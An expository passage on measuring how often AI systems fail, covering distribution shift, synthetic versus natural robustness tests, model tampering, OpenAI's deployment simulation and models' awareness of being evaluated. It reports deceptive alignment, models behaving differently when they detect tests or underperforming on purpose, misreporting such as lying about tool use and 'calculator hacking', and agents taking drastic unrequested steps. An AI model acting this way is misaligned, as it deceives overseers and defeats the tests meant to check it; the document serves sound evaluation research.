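All these results concern inferences from a maximising input to ordinary inputs, about either why a unit activates or how strongly it will. Proving that a failure is possible requires no such inference. If the shop's assistant has the same settings as in deployment, one reply containing the planted phone number proves that it can leak the number, even if the model handles jumbled messages quite differently from ordinary ones and nobody understands why the leak happened. Similarly, in the network with the added circuit, the doughnut image does activate the feather unit's replacement.

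The proof depends on measuring the failure itself. A message that strongly activates a feature labelled "private data" may still get a harmless reply from the assistant, because a feature's activation can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. In an experiment in *Beyond Input Activations* (2025), only 18 per cent of a language model's most active features were also among those with the most influence on its output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features whose activations closely match their apparent meaning are often relatively ineffective at changing what the model writes. The tester therefore has to send the message and read the reply.

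A search that finds no failure proves much less. The failure rate under any usage distribution can't exceed the true maximum of f(x). If the worst possible message caused a leak once in 1,000 tries, no mix of messages could cause leaks more often. But a search can stop at a local maximum well below the true one. A model with a circuit like the one Geirhos and colleagues built could also respond safely to everything that looks like the product of a search and still leak on ordinary messages. Repeating the search would not reveal this, but testing with ordinary messages might.

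The engineer who blocked code may also have fixed the wrong thing. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using maximising images to suggest explanations, not to confirm them. She could test her explanation on ordinary messages, such as the woman's question about her mother's parcel, by measuring the probability of a leaked address with and without a few added lines of code. If the code makes no difference, it isn't causing leaks in ordinary use, and blocking it will probably leave the mother's address exposed.

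## What happens to test results when usage changes

Suppose the engineer finds the real cause, and the assistant stops giving out the mother's address. The shop measures the failure rate again on last month's conversations and finds it very low. The next month, the shop opens a French branch and connects the assistant to its refund system. The model is the same, but the shop measured the failure rate on a mix of messages that the assistant no longer receives.

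### Why inputs change

A *distribution shift* is a change in how likely different inputs are, either between testing and deployment or during deployment. New users are a common cause, because they may write in other languages or make different kinds of requests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that the harms benchmarks miss are concentrated in non-English languages and non-Western settings.

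New tools can shift the assistant's inputs even if customers write as before. Those inputs include the records it looks up, so connecting it to the refund system adds text it has never handled. New abilities also change what customers send. If an update lets the assistant read photographs, they will start sending pictures of broken crockery. Attackers cause the most dangerous shifts because they deliberately send whatever makes the model fail.

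*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a developer can't predict what users will send next from past conversations alone, because their inputs also depend on the model's replies, the interface design and how people fit the model into their work. Some shifts also happen partway through a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots, separates changes made before a task starts from those made during it, because changes during a task also test whether the robot can adapt and recover.

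The right answer can change as well. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, customers may ask "Can I still send this back?" as often as before, but the old answer is now wrong. This is *concept drift*, and it changes f(x), the chance of failure on a given input. The calculations below assume that f(x) stays the same and only the probabilities of the inputs change.

### How far the failure rate can rise

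Let p(x) be the old usage distribution and p′(x) the new one. Suppose no input has become more than R times as likely, so that p′(x) ≤ R · p(x) for every x. Then

new failure rate = Σ p′(x) · f(x) ≤ Σ R · p(x) · f(x) = R × old failure rate.

If no message becomes more than ten times as likely when usage changes, the failure rate rises at most tenfold. If a million test conversations produced no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 1 in 334,000 before the change and is below about 1 in 33,400 after it.

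Since almost every message is unique, the shop would have to compare the frequencies of *kinds* of message and assume that the messages within each kind stay much the same. The bound gives no limit for a kind that never occurred before, because R is then infinite. But if the shop knows how much of its traffic is new, it can still calculate the most that the failure rate could rise. If new messages replace 1 per cent of the old ones, the rate can rise by at most one percentage point, even if the assistant fails on all the new ones.

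Ordinary drift may have a fairly small effect. Williams and colleagues calculated that if their replays had reproduced the deployment environment perfectly, their largest remaining error in predicting a misbehaviour rate would have been about 2.5-fold. A shift that makes rare failures more common can do much more harm. The next table shows a hypothetical case with the three kinds of message from the tilting example. Someone posts a jumbled message on a forum, and bizarre messages rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, replacing ordinary ones.

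| Message | Share before | Share after | Chance of a leak | Leaks per million before | Leaks per million after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98999 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Awkward | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| Bizarre | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 105 | 5,100 |

The failure rate rises about 49-fold, from 0.000105 to 0.0051. Bizarre messages are now 1,000 times as common and cause 98 per cent of the leaks, so the bound would have allowed a thousandfold rise. The actual factor is the average of p′(x)/p(x) over the old failures. It is much smaller than 1,000 because awkward messages, which are no more common than before, caused 95.2 per cent of those failures, and bizarre ones caused 4.8 per cent.

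Now suppose the shop had already stopped every leak from awkward messages, as it would likely have done after running realistic tests. The old rate would have been 5 leaks per million instead of 105, but the same shift would raise it a thousandfold, to 5,000. As a developer fixes the common failures, rare inputs cause a larger share of those that remain, so the failure rate depends more on those inputs staying rare.

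This is the best argument for testing with synthetic extreme inputs. A realistic test of 10,000 messages would probably include no bizarre ones. The tilted test of the same size, at T = 1, included about 820, and about 409 of them caused leaks. If the shop kept those results, it can estimate the new failure rate without rerunning the assistant by replacing each importance weight p(x)/q(x) with p′(x)/q(x). Each leak from a bizarre message then counts as 0.12 of a leak instead of 0.00012. The weighted total is about 51 leaks in 10,000 tests, a failure rate of about 0.0051.

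The argument works only if the test includes the kinds of input that later become common. That is a reasonable hope when attackers cause the shift, because they may search for inputs the same way the tester does. It is less reasonable for the French branch, since a search that produces fragments of code is unlikely to show how the assistant will respond to a polite customer in Lyon.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in training

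Wu and Hilton say that behaviour too rare to appear in training can still matter, partly because a model may handle far more inputs in deployment than in training. Training can't correct behaviour that never occurs during it, so a developer can't rely on training if a single occurrence in deployment would be a catastrophe.

Distribution shift is another reason, and here Wu and Hilton mention *goal misgeneralisation* as well as attackers. A model misgeneralises when it learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs elsewhere. A shop's assistant trained only on records that every customer was allowed to see might learn to hand over whatever a customer asks for, and nobody would notice until the shop connected it to private records.

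The hardest case is a model that uses clues to detect whether it is in training or deployment, and behaves well only in training. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. Checking more training inputs doesn't reveal the problem, because the model behaves well on all of them and starts to fail when the clues change.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing for this with an input distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model might receive in deployment. The tester would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic act under that distribution. To avoid false alarms, the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident.

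This plan requires the tester to show that catastrophes are extremely rare under the wide distribution. Suppose each deployment input is at most a million times as likely in use as in the wide distribution, and the model will handle a billion conversations. By the R-fold bound, the expected number of catastrophes is at most 10⁹ × 10⁶, or 10¹⁵, times the rate under the wide distribution. To be sure that number is below one, the tester would have to show that the rate is below 1 in 10¹⁵. Random sampling can't do that, and Wu and Hilton, working with small models, tested other methods only on rates down to 1 in a billion.

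Widening the distribution also increases R. The models used have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which can form about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token strings. A tester who made all of these equally likely would cover every short message, but R would be so large that the bound would be useless. The tester has to guess how usage might change and widen the distribution to cover those changes.

### Altered photographs and new photographs

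Testers who can't get samples of future traffic may use artificial changes in place of real ones. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from image classifiers. In the largest early study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They called a shift *synthetic* if someone had altered the images to test robustness, and *natural* if the images were unmodified.

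Their synthetic shifts included noise, blur, simulated fog and *adversarial perturbations*, which are tiny pixel changes found by searching for ones that cause errors. Of these tests, adversarial perturbations are the closest to synthetic extreme inputs. One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating the procedure used for the ImageNet test set.

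Models that do better on the old photographs usually do better on the new ones too, so comparing accuracy on the new ones alone would be misleading. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the results of 78 models with no special robustness training and used it to predict a model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before. A model's *effective robustness* is how far its accuracy after the shift exceeds that prediction. For example, if models with 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet typically get 70 per cent on the new photographs, one that gets 73 per cent has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

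Among the remaining models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations. So classifiers that withstood tiny changes chosen to cause errors were no more likely than others to do well on new photographs.

One exception was models trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video clips. The test there is whether the answer stays right from one frame to the next, and neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as an image and its perturbed version do. But the training also lowered accuracy in general, so for one common type of network these models still got fewer of the hardest frames right than models trained without it. Training on larger and more varied data was the only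 approach that helped with several natural shifts. Its gains on ImageNetV2 were small, with the best result reducing the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Taori and colleagues also looked at ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than guessing. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. One model's failures can therefore be much easier for its successors, and a tester who reuses an old collection of failures may overestimate how much a new model has improved.

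The researchers do not see these results as a reason to stop studying adversarial examples, which are a security problem whether or not they predict how models perform on ordinary photographs. They also found that some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average of all corruptions. But training models on those corruptions did not make them much more robust to new datasets.

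### When the artificial change resembles the real one

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the claim that robustness to synthetic corruptions doesn't carry over to real ones. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped classifiers with synthetic corruptions also helped with real blur.

They also collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other depictions of ImageNet objects. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 63.9 per cent of them wrong. Training it on heavily distorted images reduced this to 53.2 per cent, but its error rate on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed (7.9 per cent before and 8.0 after), so better general accuracy can't explain the improvement. Taori and colleagues analysed the same depictions and also found that this training gave substantial effective robustness.

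Hendrycks and colleagues found no such benefit when the place changed. They trained classifiers to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Photographs from an older camera or an earlier year raised the error rate slightly, from 27.2 per cent to at most 28.6. French shopfronts raised it to 56.7 per cent, and the best special training method reduced it only to 55.4. None of the methods helped much with clothing photographs that varied in the size of the garments, the camera angle and how much was hidden.

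These results make sense if a synthetic test predicts a natural shift only when both change the same aspect of the image. Distorting an image changes its textures, as does painting or blurring an object, but distortion doesn't make an American pharmacy look like a French one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that their training mainly made the networks rely less on texture, though they say the distortions may also have been too uniform to prepare the networks for differences in building architecture.

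In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They compared each model's score on 15 artificial corruptions with its score on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The average score across the corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on the real photographs, but the correlations between individual corruptions and individual real conditions varied widely.

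| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so testers can't choose an artificial corruption by its name. They can't rely on appearance either, since the artificial snow didn't look like real snow but gave the highest correlation. The models' worst score on any corruption predicted their results on the real photographs slightly better than their average score did, so testers have some reason to look at the worst case.

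The 0.759 correlation and the 0.24 found in 2020 measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, so part of their correlation may arise only because better programs do better on everything. Taori and colleagues had removed that effect.

No single artificial shift can represent all the others. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), classifiers' rankings changed with the type of shift. The number of failures rose gradually as artificial snow became heavier, but when photographs were turned into cartoons, most failures began at about the same strength of the cartoon effect.

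Artificial tests can also become less unusual over time. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models now train on vast collections of web images, many of them already blurry or noisy. A good score on such corruptions may therefore reflect training on similar images rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. They created six much stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures. Their test separated the models far more clearly than older tests did, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. The researchers intend it as a stand-in for unforeseen difficulties, but the earlier results give reason to doubt that any one set of distortions can predict them all.

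### Altering the model instead of the message

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reviewed papers on uncertainty probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to estimate how uncertain it is. In 54 per cent of the papers, the researchers had tested only one type of distribution shift, and favourable results often came from synthetic tests.

The judge that grades the replies may also face a distribution shift. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), language models that grade harmfulness do, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip on replies from adversarial tests, and their mistakes inflate the reported success of attacks. If the shop's judge made such mistakes on bizarre messages, the 50 per cent leak rate for those messages could be badly wrong, and the forecast of 5,100 leaks per million would then be wrong too. Checking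 replies for the exact phone number that was planted would avoid this problem.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) altered the model's internal activations or weights to estimate how vulnerable it would be to inputs that nobody had tried yet. They compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. Littlewood and Strigini had objected that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, so Che and colleagues had to show by experiment that a model's response to tampering is evidence of how it responds to messages.

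One study used 65 versions of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained to suppress hazardous biological knowledge, and measured how much of that knowledge different tests could recover. Two tests trained the model further, and five searched for inputs that would draw the knowledge out. For 64 of the 65 versions, the better training test recovered at least as much as the best input search. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private test that most of the team could not see. Further training recovered at least as much as that test for 60 of the 65 versions. Further training therefore usually gave a cautious estimate, because it overstated what a new kind of input could achieve.

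Tampering tests also modestly improved predictions of how well the most successful input search would do. Predictions based only on other input searches had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results, and including tampering tests raised the correlation to 0.83.

The 65 versions all come from one fairly small model, and most are snapshots from the same eight training runs, so they are less varied than their number suggests. When Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, further training again tended to do better than the input searches, but they found no reliable correlation between the two methods' results. The upper estimate is also only a pattern in these experiments, while the R-fold bound follows from its assumptions.

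Their results concern people who deliberately search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, so the results are most relevant when attackers cause the shift. A shop that rents its model may not be able to alter the model's internals, but it could ask the developer for the results of such tests. Good results would make a new jumbled message on a forum less worrying. For the French branch, the shop would probably learn more from a few hundred test conversations in French.

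## Replaying real conversations, and whether models notice tests

Once the French branch has been open for a few weeks, the shop will have real French conversations to test with. It can cut each one off partway through, let a new version of the assistant write the next reply, and check that reply before any customer uses the new version. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT on a large scale. Williams and colleagues call the method *deployment simulation*.

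### From old conversations to a forecast

Deployment simulation predicts how often a new model will misbehave after its release. It has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has been tracking.
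4. Have another model grade every reply against a fixed description of each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

In the shop's case, a woman might have asked about her own parcel, got an answer, and then asked about her mother's. The replay keeps both questions and the first answer, and the new version answers the second question. The old version wrote the first answer, so the new one may be continuing a conversation it would not have produced. The replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show what the customer would have said next. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments, but these did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

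They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which covered four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content the models should not produce, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

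### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. One came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was that each failure would stay as common as with the previous model.

For failures whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons (92 per cent), against 7 (54 per cent) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model had produced any on those prompts, so the forecast was always "no change", which counted as wrong. Without the three extremism comparisons, deployment simulation would still have led by 9 correct predictions to 7, but out of only 10.

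OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the rate forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. The next table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
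|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was more accurate than the old rate for the first three failures and less accurate for the last two. Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation was no better than assuming the previous model's rates. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the failure counts they later observed. Deployment simulation scored better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Its average would have been better without the category for fabricated facts, a common failure.

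Deployment simulation's forecasts were closer to the new rates than the old rates were in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favors simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This should have reproduced its real failure rates, but often didn't for the failures with the worst forecasts. They suspect this happened because the software that generated the replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. Such differences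 can matter a great deal. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* describes a 2026 experiment in which three leading models behaved in qualitatively different ways when only the system around them was changed.

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay that finds no failures therefore doesn't rule out a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for it, but they leave this to future work.

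Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers know of in this period. The audit in the third step would have found it before the release, but they worked this out afterwards, and the failure was fairly common. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to look for unknown failures after release by studying how users respond to the model.

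### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, using data that outsiders can't see. But the researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. They then improved the software and registered new forecasts after the release, before looking at the results.

During the analysis, the researchers found two mistakes of their own. One had weakened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption that rates would stay the same look much less accurate than it was. Both corrections weakened the case for deployment simulation. It still beat Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers no longer consider this result confirmatory. Disclosing the mistakes makes the study more credible, but it doesn't replace an independent test.

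The same grader also produced the forecasts and the real rates. If it misses half the harassment in each, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are half what they should be.

A grader can also misjudge a reply because it has too little information about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the same health and financial advice with and without a description of the person asking. For highly vulnerable users, the description lowered the average safety rating from 5 to 3 out of 7. Some of the gap remained even when the question included up to five facts about the user. A replayed conversation may contain even fewer facts, so a realistic test can still overstate how safe the advice was.

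### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside testers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to let their chats be published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a given way, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

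*Agents* are models that carry out tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors for six categories of agent-related failures were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat contains little agent use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting.

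Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For 11 of these models, they compared the results with scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, in which one language model invents high-stakes scenarios to test another. The two methods ranked those 11 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

This is a surprising amount of agreement between results from ordinary messages and results from scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary failures, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about what to refuse. They don't know which is right, but if it's the second, the agreement doesn't show that WildChat can predict serious failures.

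They also admit that the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, gave almost the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model.

### Simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because a session can include hundreds of tool calls. If the original agent opened a file last March, the new one needs to find the file as it was then. If the new agent opens a different file, the old conversation doesn't show what that file contained.

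Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another language model simulate the tools' responses. To check the simulation, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it had been at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. After these additions, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated continuation 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

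That is a large improvement, but the researchers had refined the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, while also strengthening the judge. A different judge might still spot the simulation. The model under test might too, and could then behave differently.

### Why it matters that a model notices

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. A test predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model would behave the same way in both settings. A model that behaves better when it notices a test may pass only because it noticed. A model may also behave worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences, or do badly on purpose to hide what it can do.

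To measure how recognisable different tests were, Williams and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real traffic and 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations.

An invented example shows how much this could distort a failure rate. An assistant leaks data in 1 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of the conversations in a traditional test as tests, it will leak in about 1 test conversation in 10,000. In real use, it mistakes 5.4 per cent of conversations for tests and leaks in 1 per cent of the rest, so it leaks in about 1 conversation in 106 overall. The test therefore understates the leak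 rate about 95-fold. A replay in which the assistant suspects 5.1 per cent of the conversations would give almost the same leak rate as real use.

The example assumes that the assistant acts on its suspicion. The detector's figures don't show that GPT-5.2 does so, or even that it suspected anything while it was working, because the researchers put the question to a separate copy afterwards.

They therefore also looked at the reasoning that GPT-5.2 produced before answering. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, this reasoning included a statement that the model was in such a test in 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.018 per cent of real traffic. It covered oversight more generally, such as what a grader might want, in 62 and 76 per cent of runs, compared with 0.12 per cent of real traffic. All three measures for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of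 those for real traffic.

### How well models can tell

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of models' ability to notice tests. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's design and results.

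They reported results as an *AUROC*, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so a model can do well on it and still call most real conversations tests. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), two judge models separated test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.942, but their average score for the real transcripts was 0.807, where 1 means certainly a test. Classifying about 90% of each group correctly required a threshold of 0.95.

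Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts. The AUROCs of 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of three companies' model families, the newest did best. The researchers also found two faults in earlier measurements. A set of questions that worked well with one model could work poorly with another, which lowered some AUROCs by up to 0.08. The scores also depended partly on which model had written the real transcripts, and those by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge.

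The second fault matters for replays because they keep an older model's earlier replies. Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the judge's own model write new ones, but the effect remained. OpenAI replayed conversations within one family of models, so the fault may have mattered little in its tests. A tester who replays ChatGPT conversations with another company's model has more reason to check for it.

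Much of models' ability to notice tests seems to depend on superficial clues. Williams and colleagues read the detector's reasoning and found that it relied largely on exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested open models on prompts in which format and context varied separately. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well before did no better than guessing. Testers may therefore be able to hide a test from some models just by changing its format, though stronger models may use subtler clues.

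Training can also increase a model's awareness of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher from the 2025 study describes a model whose measured awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late stage of one training run.

### Whether they behave differently

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently because they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. When Schoen and colleagues added thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, the rate of covert actions changed. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activations to make them more or less aware of tests. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. But Knecht and colleagues added and removed thoughts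 about being tested in open models and found at most small effects on the answers.

The experiments may disagree because the models differ in more than one respect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. If a model has a high AUROC, its test results may therefore still be right, but the tester can't assume so.

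*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so reading its reasoning doesn't settle whether it noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that a simple classifier could use each model's internal activations to tell test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7. Some models therefore represent the difference even if they never mention it.

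Testers with access to a model's activations can also try adjusting them during a test so that the model behaves as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues succeeded in doing this with a model they had deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. They knew what behaviour to expect because they had trained it in, but a tester adjusting an unfamiliar model has no known behaviour to compare the result with.

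If a model notices that it is being tested, this casts less doubt on a failure than on a clean result. A leak in a test still proves that the shop's assistant can leak, because the assistant can recognise a tester only through its input, and the same input would have the same effect in use. But a failure that occurs only in an obviously artificial scenario may depend on clues that real conversations don't contain, in which case it proves only that the model can fail when those clues are present.

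### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Replaying real conversations works for testing ordinary use, but few of them give an agent the chance to sabotage a competitor or copy itself to another computer. Testers usually have to invent such situations. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make invented scenarios harder for models to recognise as tests.

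Ahlqvist and colleagues used Petri, in which an auditor model receives a short instruction about what to test, then plays the user and makes up the tools' responses for up to 30 turns. To measure realism, they showed the tested model one transcript of an audit and one of real use, and asked it to rank them by realism. The *realism win rate* is how often it ranked the audit higher. If the two were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50 per cent.

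Their first technique, critique refinement, uses copies of the tested model to make the auditor's steps more realistic. Before each turn, the auditor drafts four versions of its next step. One copy generates suggestions for making each draft look more like real use, and the auditor rewrites the draft. This happens twice, and then another copy picks the most convincing version. The table shows the results for 149 instructions.

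| Tested model | Standard audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models still ranked the real transcript as more realistic at least 74 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, was wrong more often. In an experiment with an earlier version of the technique, the rate at which it judged the audit more realistic than real use rose from 66 to 83 per cent.

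The second technique applies to coding agents. The researchers run the model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, instead of describing one to it, and control what the model sees there. This raised the realism win rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9 to 21 per cent, but the rate for the other four models reached only 2 or 3 per cent. Using both techniques together gave the highest rate for every model.

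The subject alone makes high-stakes scenarios easy to distinguish from everyday coding. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also had the auditor recreate 50 ordinary coding sessions, starting from the real first message, and compared each recreation with the original. The best rates either technique achieved for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were still below 20 per cent, so the simulated surroundings must still have revealed that the sessions were audits.

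Greater realism also changed what the audits found. The more realistic audits were less blunt and built up more gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in them. It went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, often after identifying the problem in its reasoning, though it had refused blunter versions. GPT-5.5 behaved better. Much of its worrying behaviour in standard audits consisted of drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits no longer created the situations that provoked them. Because the requests changed, these results don't show how the models would have responded to the *same* requests without noticing a test.

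The critiques also tended to steer the auditor away from its instruction, because realistic conversations are usually mundane. The effect was modest for three models but large for GPT-5.5, where a score for keeping to the instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The researchers then tried longer audits, of up to 235 turns, using a similar amount of computing. The worst behaviour in these was worse than with critique refinement, but the audits were less realistic. They recommend longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, and critique refinement for testers who worry that a model is behaving differently because it suspects a test.

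Language models made all these judgements, and the researchers checked only the one about stated awareness against human labels. Critique refinement also lets a model help design its own test, so a model could give bad advice in order to pass, although the researchers saw no sign of this. Anthropic supplied most of the computing power, employs one of the two senior authors, and made three of the five models in the coding experiment.

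### The risks of a realistic test

Realistic tests need private data, so OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and removed identifying details automatically. It left out temporary chats and business accounts, as well as conversations with attached files, which its software couldn't process. The forecasts therefore describe only the remaining traffic. If people choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions, the replay will miss the conversations in which a leak would do the most harm.

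Privacy also makes results harder to check. Ahlqvist and colleagues published the WildChat conversations they used for comparison, but not the coding sessions, which coworkers had donated for internal use only.

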